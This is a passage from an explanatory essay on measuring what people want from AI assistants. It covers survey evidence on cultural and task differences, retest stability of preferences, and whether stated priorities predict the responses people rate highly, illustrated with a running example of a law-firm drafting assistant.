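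The team should also check any group difference it plans to act on. It can calculate the gap between litigators and property lawyers, for example, in both the human and the simulated answers, and see whether the simulated gap is wider or reversed. In an earlier study by Bisbee and colleagues (2024), 48% of the statistical relationships in simulated data differed significantly from those in the human data, and about a third of those that differed were reversed.

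Rerunning the model with the scale reversed and the role reworded shows how much its answers depend on the prompt. The team should also count unusable replies. When Chen and colleagues asked the smallest Llama model for probabilities on the international questions, 85% of its output was invalid, so an average of the rest would have meant little.

If the model's warmth ratings are consistently one point too high, the team can subtract a point, but only for tasks similar to those it checked. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) proposes a procedure for such corrections that returns "correction unavailable" when its conditions aren't met. The drafting team could follow the same rule and leave the yearly appeal blank until it has asked some lawyers who argue appeals.

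## How preferences differ between people, countries and tasks

Simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between groups, so a designer has to ask real people to learn how large those differences are. Suppose three lawyers at each of three law firms rate how imaginative a drafting assistant should be, from 1 (practical) to 5 (imaginative), for a routine lease and for an appeal. The table lists each firm's lawyers in the same order for both tasks.

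| Firm | Lease | Appeal | Average | What would suit the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 2, 2, 5 | 2, 2, 5 | 3 | A personal setting |
| Birch | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4 | 3 | A default for each task |
| Cedar | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 5, 5 | 3 | A default for leases and a personal setting for appeals |

The lawyers at Ash differ from each other, but each wants the same behaviour on both tasks, so the assistant can ask each of them once and remember the answer. The Birch lawyers agree with each other and want more imagination for appeals than for leases, so the assistant only needs to recognise the task. The Cedar lawyers agree about leases but disagree about appeals. The average answer is 3 at every firm, although no lawyer gave a 3.

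A researcher can tell these firms apart only if the same lawyers rate both tasks. If one group had rated leases and another appeals, a 5 for an appeal could reflect either the lawyer or the task. Even with the full table, the single 2 for appeals at Cedar might be the lawyer's considered view or a mistake. Only a second rating from that lawyer would help show which.

### Six occupations in twenty countries

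Dong and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries, with samples representative of each country by age and gender. They asked about doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each job requires warmth, sincerity, tolerance, fairness, competence, determination, intelligence and imagination. After a one-minute video about AI, they used the same scale to rate how much of each trait AI "at its full potential" could have. They then rated how afraid they were of AI in each job.

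For each person and job, the researchers counted the traits on which AI's potential was at least as high as the job's requirement. For example, if someone thinks a judge needs 40 for warmth and AI could reach 50, warmth counts as a match. Fairness doesn't count if she thinks a judge needs 90 and AI could reach 70. Each extra match, out of a possible eight, was associated with about one point less fear on the 100-point scale. The count explained only 0.4% of the variation in individual fear, so it is almost no help in predicting how afraid a particular person will be.

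The relationship was much stronger between averages. When the researchers averaged the answers for each job in each country, the number of matches explained 40% of the variation in fear, largely because averaging over 500 people cancels out most of their individual differences. Some jobs also caused more fear than others across the whole sample, and the figure fell to 15% once the researchers allowed for that. People's requirements for the job explained 28.5% by themselves, while their views of what AI could be like explained almost nothing. A survey that asked only about AI would therefore have missed most of what these averages could predict.

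Average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. But people in different countries largely agreed about which jobs they most feared AI doing. AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were the least or second least feared in 17. A summary by the Max Planck Society, *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace*, suggests this is because people can decide for themselves what to do with a news story but have little choice about a court's verdict. The survey didn't test this explanation. The eight traits don't explain the fear of AI judges either, because people were typically much more afraid of them than the number of matches predicted.

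To check that the differences between countries were real, Dong and colleagues built 20 artificial countries, each from 500 answers drawn at random from the whole sample. Depending on the job, the variance in average fear was 1.0 to 4.2 across the artificial countries and 13.2 to 37.1 across the real ones. The real differences are far too large to be chance, but they are small compared with the differences between individuals. The variance of an average of 500 random answers is about 1/500 of the variance between individuals, so the artificial countries imply an individual variance of very roughly 1,000. On that estimate, country accounts for only a few percent of the variation in fear.

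It isn't clear why the countries differ. The researchers tried national measures of wealth, religiosity, the rule of law, AI development and several cultural dimensions, and none correlated significantly with fear in any job. With 20 countries, a correlation is only significant above about 0.44, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. But the Max Planck Society goes beyond the evidence when it suggests that history, media narratives and AI policy significantly shape these attitudes. In China, Japan and Turkey, having more matches was not associated with less fear, although the researchers point out that a few exceptions among 20 countries could be chance.

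Participants also guessed how afraid most people in their country were. Their guesses were close to their own level of fear and usually too high. Paying participants in South Korea and the United Kingdom for accuracy made no significant difference. This is a reason to survey a firm's lawyers directly, because a partner who answers for them may mostly be reporting her own view.

### Control and connection

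In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Ge, Xu and colleagues asked more directly how people want AI to behave, which the designer of a court-filing assistant can't learn from people's fear of an AI judge. They drew on research in cultural psychology which finds that European Americans tend to see a person as separate from the surroundings and acting on them, while Chinese people tend to see a person as connected to the surroundings and adjusting to them. The researchers expected European Americans to want more control over AI and Chinese respondents to want more connection with it, with African Americans, who are familiar with both outlooks, falling in between.

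The main survey included 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each read about one imagined future system, such as one that runs a home or finds errors on an assembly line, and rated the importance of control and of connection from 1 to 5. The published differences between the groups imply roughly these averages:

| Group | Control over AI | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
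| European Americans | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| African Americans | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Chinese | 3.7 | 3.8 |

All three groups thought control was important, but the Chinese respondents valued connection about as much. They rated control lower and connection higher than the other two groups did, so a general tendency to give higher or lower ratings can't explain the result.

The groups differed more on nine questions that asked them to choose between two descriptions. For example, 82% of Chinese respondents wanted an AI with feelings and emotions, compared with 44% of African Americans and 24% of European Americans. 89% of Chinese respondents and 33% of European Americans preferred an AI that "behaves differently across different situations". That phrase can describe an adaptable system or an unpredictable one, and people reading it in Chinese may have understood it differently from people reading it in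 English.

The Chinese respondents were also about nine years younger than the European Americans, 70% of them were men, and they answered through a different survey platform. Based on its correlation with wanting connection, age would account for only about 0.2 of the 1.2-point gap between these two groups. The effects of language and platform are harder to rule out because everyone in the Chinese group shared them. That problem doesn't affect the half-point gap between the two American groups, which shows that a single national default can overlook differences within a country.

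Within a country, people's views of AI also depend on its use. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, Americans broadly accept using AI to identify criminal suspects but strongly oppose using it to watch crowds at protests.

### Different tasks in the same job

The same worker can feel differently about two parts of her job. A nurse surveyed for *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but recording vital signs less meaningful. On tasks that felt pointless, workers preferred an AI system that was fast, simple, practical and strict about rules, and they cared less about explanations and imagination. This finding comes from comparing the most pointless third of tasks with the least pointless third, so it may partly reflect differences between the people who rated them.

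The paper's result on automation separates the two better, because the statistical model holds the task constant. Among people who rated the same task, those who found it one standard deviation more pointless rated their desire for AI to take it over 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. Two nurses who both record vital signs may therefore want different amounts of automation.

Software developers have given more detailed answers about their own tasks. For *AI Where It Matters* (2025), Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues emailed 8,000 Microsoft developers in July 2025 and analysed 860 valid responses. Each developer answered questions about two or three kinds of work and, for each, chose the five most important qualities in an AI tool from a list of eight.

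Overall, developers picked reliability and safety 85% of the time, and fairness and inclusiveness 32% of the time each. The table shows how the chance of picking a quality changed with the kind of work, as estimated by the researchers' model for a developer with average experience and attitudes. "Goal maintenance" means staying aligned with what the user is trying to do.

| Quality | When developing software | In another kind of work |
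|---|---|---|
| Reliability and safety | 95% | 90% in design and planning |
| Privacy and security | 89% | 94% in quality and risk management |
| Goal maintenance | 82% | 87% in design and planning |
| Fairness | 17% | 39% in documentation, communication, mentoring and learning |
| Inclusiveness | 17% | 33% in documentation, communication, mentoring and learning |

When developers use AI for creative work, their odds of picking reliability as a priority fall by half. Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that developers relax their demand for reliability there, but a typical developer would still pick it nine times out of ten. The change in fairness matters more for design, because few developers prioritise fairness in a coding tool, but about two in five do when the tool helps them deal with people.

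Developers also differed over how much of a task to hand over to AI. Many wanted help with documentation, which only 31% said fitted their interests or professional identity, but wanted to do the mentoring themselves. They disagreed about coding, which 97% identified with. One developer wanted AI to write routine code they knew how to write but didn't want to, while another wanted no AI-written code because writing it was the enjoyable part of the job. Like the lawyers at Cedar, these two need a separate setting for coding, whatever they want for other tasks.

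Two later papers use the same survey. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) draws on the written answers to identify 22 systems that developers want built, and *What Should I Do?* (2026) draws on them to produce 105 guidelines on where to use or resist AI in particular tasks. They add detail but don't independently confirm the survey's findings.

*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reports that its 22 participants most often wanted help with generating tests. None chose managing policies or permissions, and the paper concludes that they had no interest in AI for security-critical work. But analysing code for defects and vulnerabilities was among their more popular choices. They may welcome an AI system that finds security holes but not one that decides who gets access, and a general question about "security" would not show that difference.

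### Consulting the public about model behaviour

A general-purpose assistant has users in every country and occupation, so its developer can't survey each occupation separately. Some AI companies have consulted the public instead. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere collected principles from the public and trained a language model on them. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, how AI models should behave.

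OpenAI compared these views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants each saw 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might want different answers, and ranked four responses to each without having read the Model Spec. OpenAI had a language model rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec. The model's rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time, with high agreement on honesty about uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and set some aside.

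The 80% is hard to interpret. People agree more easily when one of the four responses is plainly bad. The model that ranked the responses had also been trained on human preferences, so it may have agreed with participants for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec. Participants judged each prompt in isolation, so, as OpenAI acknowledges, someone could approve of an erotic response without considering the safety of children who use the same system. Participants also had to read English, which probably excluded many of the people whose views would have differed most.

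An average also doesn't show whether everyone disagrees occasionally or the same people disagree every time. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the disagreements among these participants, who had also rated possible criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, no response could fully satisfy two of the positively rated criteria, which were to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it and to include relevant Islamic context.

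To score a response, the researchers multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one with the same average from a single person. This gives some weight to unusual requests, but it doesn't solve the problem of the three law firms. If ten people rate "take a clear position" at +8 and ten rate it at −8, the average is zero, and the criterion has no effect on the score even though all twenty people care about it. The researchers recommend reporting results separately for subgroups when opinions split like this.

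In a follow-up, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two responses a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking for about 75% of pairs. A company can therefore predict fairly well what its users want as a group and still often be wrong about an individual user.

### How much demographics add

In Choudhuri and colleagues' survey of developers, the kind of work, experience, and attitudes to risk and technology together explained 3% to 7% of the variation in whether developers picked each of the eight qualities. When the model also included each developer's general tendency to pick that quality, it explained 29% to 44%. Developers with similar experience who did the same kind of work still wanted different things.

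These models leave out gender and country, which developers could choose to report. Because a developer's gender and country are the same for every task she rates, any effect they have is already included in the 24 to 40 percentage points attributed to differences between developers, unless that effect varies by task. Those points also include personality, habits and every other difference between developers, and demographics probably account for only a small part of them.

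The figures for individuals may be too high and those for tasks too low. Developers answered about all their kinds of work in one sitting of 10 to 15 minutes, so someone who ticked the same five boxes each time to finish sooner would appear to have firm preferences. The kinds of work are also broad ("Quality and risk management" covers testing, code review and security), and more specific tasks might have explained more of the differences in answers.

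Culture had a larger effect in the survey by Ge and colleagues, where cultural group explained 17% of the variation in how much people valued connection with AI and 5% of the variation in how much they valued control. However, the researchers chose groups that they expected to differ, based on their theory. Even for connection, a randomly chosen European American respondent would want more than a randomly chosen Chinese respondent about one time in five. An assistant that set its warmth by nationality would therefore be too warm or too distant for many people.

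A team can check whether demographics are worth using in its own product. It can predict each lawyer's ratings from the average for the task, then add her experience, then her country, and test each version on lawyers whose answers it held back. A firm with offices in Chicago and Beijing might find that country improves predictions for warmth but not for strictness. It could then give the two offices different default levels of warmth and the same default strictness, and let each lawyer change either setting.

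## Whether people give the same answer later

A default or personal setting is useful only as long as people still want it. A team has to ask people again to learn how long that is, and the way it asks can change how consistent the same people's answers seem.

### How to run a retest

A retest after an hour mostly checks the lawyer's memory. After a year, her caseload and the assistant may both have changed, so a different answer doesn't mean the first was wrong. A gap of a week or two is a reasonable compromise for measuring how much her answers vary when nothing important has changed. If the team plans to keep a default for a year, it should also ask again after several months.

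When a team asks someone the same question again, it should not show her the old answer at first, because agreeing with it is easier than thinking again. Once she has answered, the team can show her both answers and ask which one she stands by and why. Comparing the two answers gives a fair measure of how stable her view is, and the one she stands by is closer to a preference she endorses.

Telling a changed mind from a careless answer takes more than two answers. The team can ask some questions twice in one session, far enough apart that people are unlikely to notice. Suppose 15% of answers change within half an hour and 18% change over three months. Most of the three-month change is then probably noise. For a single person, the pattern of answers gives a clue:

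| Lawyer | March | Half an hour later | June | September | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | practical | practical | imaginative | imaginative | She changed her mind |
| Second | practical | imaginative | practical | imaginative | She finds it a close call, or isn't reading |
| Third | practical | practical | practical | imaginative | Too early to tell |

One item is weak evidence, though, because someone who answered by tossing a coin would have a one in eight chance of switching once and keeping the new answer, as the first lawyer did between March and June. The team should check whether her related answers changed too, for example whether she now also wants the assistant to suggest alternative clauses.

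### When people see their old answer

Kirk and colleagues retested people after a much longer gap. In September 2025, about 22 months after the original *PRISM* survey, 530 returning participants reread the instructions they had written for an AI system. Of these, 488 (92%) agreed or strongly agreed that the text still represented their preferences. Everyone was then invited to edit the text until it represented their preferences, and 248 people (46.8%) changed something. Since only 42 people had not agreed, at least 206 of those who made changes had said that the old text still represented them.

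People who edited their essays inserted, deleted or replaced 121 characters on average, and the average across all participants was 57. The original essays averaged 40 words, so 121 characters, or about twenty words, is perhaps half of a typical essay, though Kirk and colleagues call these edits small. A language model sorted the edits into nine types. Some people only corrected spelling or grammar, so the 46.8% who made edits is not the share who changed their minds. Others added exceptions to a rule, replaced it, made it depend on the topic, asked for evidence, or set tighter limits, such as not acting as a therapist.

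The researchers also compared the themes in the old and new texts. Only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%. The study itself may have caused part of this rise, because participants had just ranked AI models by how personalised they seemed. The stability of the other themes is weaker evidence of steady views than it seems, because 282 people edited nothing, so their texts were identical at both dates.

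This test is lenient because participants saw their old answer and had to say whether they agreed with it, which favours agreement. Objecting also meant more work at the end of a study that took 52 minutes on average. Many general instructions, such as "be honest", are hard to disagree with, even for someone who would now write something quite different. Only about a third of the original 1,500 participants took part.

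Still, very few people rejected what they had written earlier, even though the share of the group using AI language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3% over the same period. If an assistant shows a lawyer her saved instruction and asks whether to keep it, she will probably say yes. A team that wants to know whether she would write the same instruction again needs a blind test.

### When people don't see it

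The same study includes a stricter comparison, made over minutes, between participants' ratings and rankings of the four AI models. This comparison served earlier as a benchmark for simulated twins. The favourite was the same in both 68.8% of the time, and about 78% of pairs were in the same order, assuming ties were rare. The disagreement reflects the change of format and ordinary noise, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of time.

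In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of AI responses to their own past questions. In each pair, only one response drew on stored information about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They did so in 74% of cases where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". With a sample this small, that gap could be due to chance. Participants could answer "about the same" the second time, so the other 32% were not all reversals.

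The most thorough retests concern a different subject: which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people 60 pairs of fictional patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their details to make the repeats harder to recognise. Their larger experiment yielded usable data from 52 people. People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial pairs.

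Those percentages are higher than the rate at which people would give the same answer on a single retest. Someone who picks the same patient 86% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). After allowing for differences between participants, the average rate of differing answers for the controversial pairs is roughly one in five.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people's answers changed. The researchers discarded sessions in which people failed an attention check, for example by giving the kidney to a patient whose life it would shorten. Participants also had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On one controversial pair, unusual answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for usual ones. People were also less consistent when their other choices implied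 that they valued the two patients almost equally. A lawyer may likewise answer consistently about whether an assistant should report errors but inconsistently about how imaginative it should be.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study with a similar design, analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Depending on the pair, 6% to 20% of answers differed from the person's usual one. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, to see whether the rule behind the choices had changed. For 55 people, the answers were relatively unsteady but the rule was relatively steady, which suggests noise or close calls. For another 153, both were relatively unsteady. These counts don't show how common instability is, because the researchers divided the groups at the median.

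A fitted rule can also appear to change when the person's actual rule hasn't. Boerstler and colleagues checked this with artificial respondents who followed a fixed rule without error. In the larger experiment, models fitted to different sessions disagreed on about 11% of all possible pairs, compared with 20% for real people. More than half of the apparent change could therefore come from fitting a model to only 60 choices.

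Both kidney studies asked laypeople to make unfamiliar, hypothetical decisions, and several researchers worked on both. A lawyer who reads drafts every day may have firmer views about them.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 cases in *PRISM* where the same person had happened to rate nearly the same exchange twice. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's ratings.) In 136 of these cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers call this a *non-attitude*, an answer from someone with no real opinion. But *PRISM* participants rated up to four responses side by side, so the reply may have scored 10 because a better one appeared next to it.

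The overall rate of 20% is also uncertain. The paper gives an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 cases. For that average to be right, the 136 inconsistent cases would have to differ by nearly 60 points on average, yet the 44 exact repeats among them differed by only 35. The researchers classed 25 of those 44 as non-attitudes. They had selected all 44 for being inconsistent, so that proportion doesn't show how often people rate without having an opinion.

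Dropping inconsistent respondents can change the result. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, the more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Some of the consistent raters may have scored nearly everything as very harmful, which leaves little room for their ratings to vary. Consistency also doesn't prove that people understood the question. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a retest while answering a different question from the one the researcher intended.

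None of these retests asked workers to rate the traits of an AI system on a task they do and then asked them again later, so we can't use the retests to judge how stable the ratings collected by Ranjit and colleagues are. Chen and colleagues note that participants gave the *PRISM* importance ratings only once, so the stability of those ratings is untested too.

### How unreliable answers hide a real relation

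Unstable answers make it harder to see whether people act on what they say. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, then on average

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the statement × reliability of the behaviour measure).

Suppose lawyers' underlying preferences for imaginative drafts correlate at 0.6 with their usual choices between drafts. If the survey answer has a reliability of 0.6 and the measure of their choices has a reliability of 0.5, a researcher will observe a correlation of 0.6 × √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.33. The survey would seem to explain 11% of the variation in choices, although the underlying preference explains 36%. The researcher would need about 70 lawyers for an 80% chance of detecting the relation, compared with 20 if both measures were perfectly reliable.

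A reliability of 0.6 is realistic for a single difficult question. On the kidney pair that divided participants most evenly, the stability figures imply a correlation of about 0.6 between two answers from the same person. Measures of behaviour can be much less reliable. Chen and colleagues split each *PRISM* participant's conversations randomly into two halves and estimated from each half how much the person favoured concrete features such as length in their ratings. The two estimates correlated at 0.02 on average. Using all the conversations would raise the reliability to about 0.04, and a true correlation of 0.6 with a survey answer of reliability 0.6 would then be measured as about 0.09.

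The correlations between halves were about as low in simulations where people had stable differences of the estimated size, so the low correlations don't show that the participants were fickle. The median participant had only six conversations, too few to measure the weights well. The reasons people gave for their choices were much more consistent, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between halves.

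Taking more measurements raises the expected correlation. In the example, averaging two survey answers raises their reliability from 0.6 to 0.75, and doubling the number of choices raises that of the choices from 0.5 to 0.67. The expected correlation then rises from 0.33 to 0.42. A researcher can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, but this magnifies chance errors too. The 92% from *PRISM-X* can't be used in that calculation because it is a rate of agreement with a statement, not a reliability.

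### Good reasons to change an answer

Experience can make a later answer better than an earlier one. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person rated a set of images again after six months. The weighted kappa between the two sets of ratings was 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers examined the changed ratings and concluded that the person had become more sensitive to errors of representation. If they are right, the kappa is low partly because the rater learned something. But with only one rater, it's hard to rule out a change of mood or standards.

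Seeing a system fail can have a similar effect. A lawyer may not care whether an assistant shows its sources until it cites a case that doesn't exist. She hadn't seen this problem when she first answered, so her earlier answer wasn't careless. She may also overreact in the first week after that, so the team should ask again once she has used the assistant for a while with it working normally.

New capabilities can change a person's answer even when their aim stays the same. Suppose the lawyer asked for short drafts because long ones took too long to check. If a new version of the system marks the few clauses that need her attention, she may now prefer long drafts, though she still wants to spend little time checking them.

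If the lawyer has learned something, the assistant should follow her latest answer, but if her answers vary at random, an average of all of them is a better guide. The team often can't tell which has happened from her choices alone. In a study by Keswani and colleagues, many participants relied on fewer details in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them. A team can avoid some of this guesswork by saving the lawyer's reason along with her answer. When a new version of the assistant marks the doubtful clauses, the team can find everyone who chose short drafts to save checking time and ask them again.

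## Whether stated preferences predict which responses people reward

A lawyer may tell her drafting assistant that accuracy matters most, then give her highest ratings to the longest drafts. An assistant built to follow her stated priority would then differ from one trained on her ratings. Chen and colleagues examined how closely the stated priorities of 1,396 *PRISM* participants matched the ratings they later gave to 29,347 responses from 21 models.

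### Comparing answers to the same prompt

A participant may rate an answer highly because it was good, because the question was easy or because the participant is generous. To separate these, Chen and colleagues compared only the answers that different models gave to the same opening message from the same person. They subtracted each person's average score for those answers, so a generous participant's scores of 95, 90, 85 and 70 and a strict participant's scores of 45, 40, 35 and 20 would both become +10, +5, 0 and −15. The analysis also adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where the answer appeared on the screen.

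The researchers measured twelve features of each answer's text. Seven were proxies for the attributes in the survey. For "factual and informative", they counted numbers and capitalised words, and for "safe" they counted phrases that express caution. The survey had no questions about the other five: length, lists and headings, positive tone, phrases that praise or validate the user, and language typical of refusals.

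Length had the strongest relation to ratings. With the other features held constant, an answer one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points out of 100. Relevance to the prompt added 3.69 points, lists and headings added 1.93, and refusal language took away 2.14. Cautious phrases made almost no difference (0.05). The 50-word limit in *PRISM* did not remove the effect of length, because the median answer still had 57 words and answers still varied enough in length to affect ratings.

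Later in the conversations, when participants rated two answers from the same model at each turn, the longer answer still scored higher, by 1.84 points per standard deviation. When answers are this short, the extra words may contain a second reason or an example that a sensible reader would want, so this result doesn't prove that people reward padding.

### Three ways to measure an attribute

To test whether people reward what they say matters to them, Chen and colleagues let the weight on each attribute vary from person to person:

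her weight on an attribute = the average weight + γ × her relative priority for that attribute.

A positive γ means that people who put an attribute above the others also reward it more. In the main planned test, which used the seven text measures, γ averaged 0.09 with a standard error of 0.08, so it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The clearest exception was that people who rated helpfulness as more important gave somewhat more weight to relevance, but this result remained significant after correction for multiple tests only with the original 0–100 ratings.

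The text measures were crude, so these results don't necessarily show that people don't know what they like. The count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relation to how factual participants found an answer (0.01 on a standardized scale), and even length was more strongly related (0.09). Someone who values facts would therefore have little reason to reward answers with a higher count. The researchers then measured each attribute in two more ways and compared all three measures in a joint model.

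| How the researchers measured an attribute | What it means for "factual and informative" | Average γ in the joint model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text measure | Numbers and capitalised words in the answer | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| A combination of all twelve text features | The mix of features that best predicts how factual readers find an answer | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| A profile of the model | How factual other participants found the answers they had chosen from that model | 0.85 | 0.23 |

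With the profiles, people's stated priorities did predict their ratings. For example, people who prioritised creativity tended to give higher ratings to models that other participants found especially creative. The effect is modest. Two people whose relative priorities for an attribute are +1 and −1 would differ in their ratings by about 1.7 points for each standard deviation in a model's profile, while one person's ratings of the answers to a single prompt typically spanned 52 points.

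A weakness of the profiles is that models people find factual also tend to seem helpful and well written. Across the 21 models, the seven profiles had an average correlation of 0.92. Chen and colleagues therefore checked whether the effect only reflected general quality. An effect of 0.29 remained after they removed what the profiles had in common. When they paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, γ averaged −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs in the same analysis, so the relation is specific to the attribute. But each profile describes a whole model, so a lawyer's priorities may help a firm choose between two models without showing which of two drafts from the same model she will prefer.

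### Requests about length

Participants could also write comments after each conversation, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. Chen and colleagues used simple text rules to find these requests, and detected at least one for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer answers from 24%. An independent coder agreed with about three-quarters of the requests the rules flagged, but the rules missed roughly four in five of those the coder found.

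Even so, participants who more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that someone who always asked for shorter answers would barely reward extra length. The relation was weaker but still reliable when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, so the requests were not just comments on the answers people had just rated. Participants' relative priorities for the seven attributes added no detectable information about the weight they gave length.

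This makes sense because "make it shorter" is about length, while "factual and informative" isn't. A team that wants to know how long a lawyer's drafts should be can ask her about length, preferably after she has read a few. Timing may also explain part of the difference, since the people who made requests in *PRISM* had already seen the models' answers, while everyone rated the seven attributes before seeing any.

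### How much personal information helps

Chen and colleagues tested whether adding different kinds of information about a participant helps predict which answers that participant will prefer. They started with a *pooled model*, which uses the same weights for everyone. In held-out conversations, it ranked 65.8% of pairs of answers in the same order as the participant did.

| Change to the pooled model | Change in pairs ordered correctly (percentage points) |
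|---|---|
| Stated priorities, combined with text features | −0.23 |
| Stated priorities, combined with model profiles | +0.02 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| The person's taste for particular models | +0.13 |
| Requests and comments from other conversations | +0.13 |
| A more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

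A gain of 0.13 percentage points means 13 more correct pairs in 10,000. Only the gain from requests and comments was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the researchers did not correct for making twelve comparisons. Improving the model for everyone helped about eight times as much as the best personal information.

People want different things, even though the gains are small. The researchers estimate that the weight on length averages 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If those weights follow a normal curve, about one participant in eleven would give longer answers lower ratings. It is hard to identify those participants from about six conversations each. A lawyer who rates drafts every day for a year would provide far more data, so a firm can't judge from these results whether personalisation would work for her.

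### Four explanations

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations for a weak relation between what people say they want and which responses they reward. The explanations overlap, and each could be partly right.

The result with the profiles counts against *limited self-insight* as the whole explanation, because if it were, people's statements should predict little however the researchers measured the attributes. But people may still misjudge why an answer appeals to them. The reasons they gave for choosing an answer were closely related to how they perceived it (0.55 on a standardized scale) and hardly related to its length relative to the alternatives (0.045). Someone who says "I chose it because it was helpful" may be right that it seemed helpful but unaware that its length made it seem so.

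A *measurement mismatch* would mean that the researchers measured something other than what people had in mind. This explanation fits the rise in γ from the text measures to the profiles and the poor match between most text measures and people's perceptions. The evidence is less clear for the combination of features, because its γ did not differ reliably from that of the text measures or the profiles.

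The profiles may also have an advantage unrelated to perception. They average many people's opinions, which removes much of the noise, and cover only answers that someone had chosen as the best. Chen and colleagues group these possibilities under *aggregation, reliability and general quality*. Their checks make general quality an unlikely explanation by itself, but can't rule out the other two.

Finally, *context dependence* means that people want different things from one request to the next. In conversations about controversial subjects, participants rewarded length by 1.68 more points per standard deviation and penalised refusal language less. A lawyer who states one priority for all her work can't express that variation, even if she knows her own preferences well.

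The researchers added the comparison of all three measures after writing their analysis plan, so it needs a test on new data. *PRISM* is also limited for this purpose because the models date from late 2023, the answers were short, and the raters were paid crowdworkers who had no use for the answers afterwards. Reading an extra twenty words took them a few seconds. A lawyer who has to check an extra four pages before a deadline may reward length much less.

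### Readers of fiction

In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about creative writing. They paid 60 readers $100 each to answer 34 survey questions, including why they read, which genres they like and how much they value qualities such as rich characters or surprising plots. Each reader then chose one passage from each of 100 pairs of short passages. Three readers judged each pair, and they agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

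The researchers report that a reader's choices predicted her other choices far better than her stated tastes did. A small language model trained on 90 of her choices was right about 75.7% of the time on the remaining ten. The best method that used stated tastes was right 62% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That gap is probably overstated. The researchers got the 75.7% figure by testing the model at ten stages of training and keeping the results with the best score on the test choices. If they chose the best stage separately for each set of ten choices, luck alone could produce high scores, because the best of ten independent rounds of guessing on ten choices averages about 74%. The stages of one model are not independent, so the inflation would be smaller, but it could still be large. Logistic regression, a simpler method without this selection step, scored about 62%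 when trained on a reader's own choices, which is no better than the best result from stated tastes.

The result for stated tastes is also hard to interpret. The best method first learned what readers in general prefer, then adjusted this to fit each person's survey answers. The main results don't include a version without this adjustment, so the stated tastes may have contributed a lot or very little to the 62% to 63%.

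Chung and colleagues suggest that their questions may have missed what matters in a short passage, that 60 readers may be too few, or that people's statements may contradict their choices. Some statements did match people's choices. In one group with similar choices, all nine readers had said they enjoyed crime, mystery or thrillers, and their choices favoured suspense. "Crime" is easier to recognise in a passage than "skillful and rich language", which may be why it was more useful. In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, where people wrote instructions for the same kind of decision they were about to make, choices had only a small advantage over the instructions.

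### What models learn from ratings

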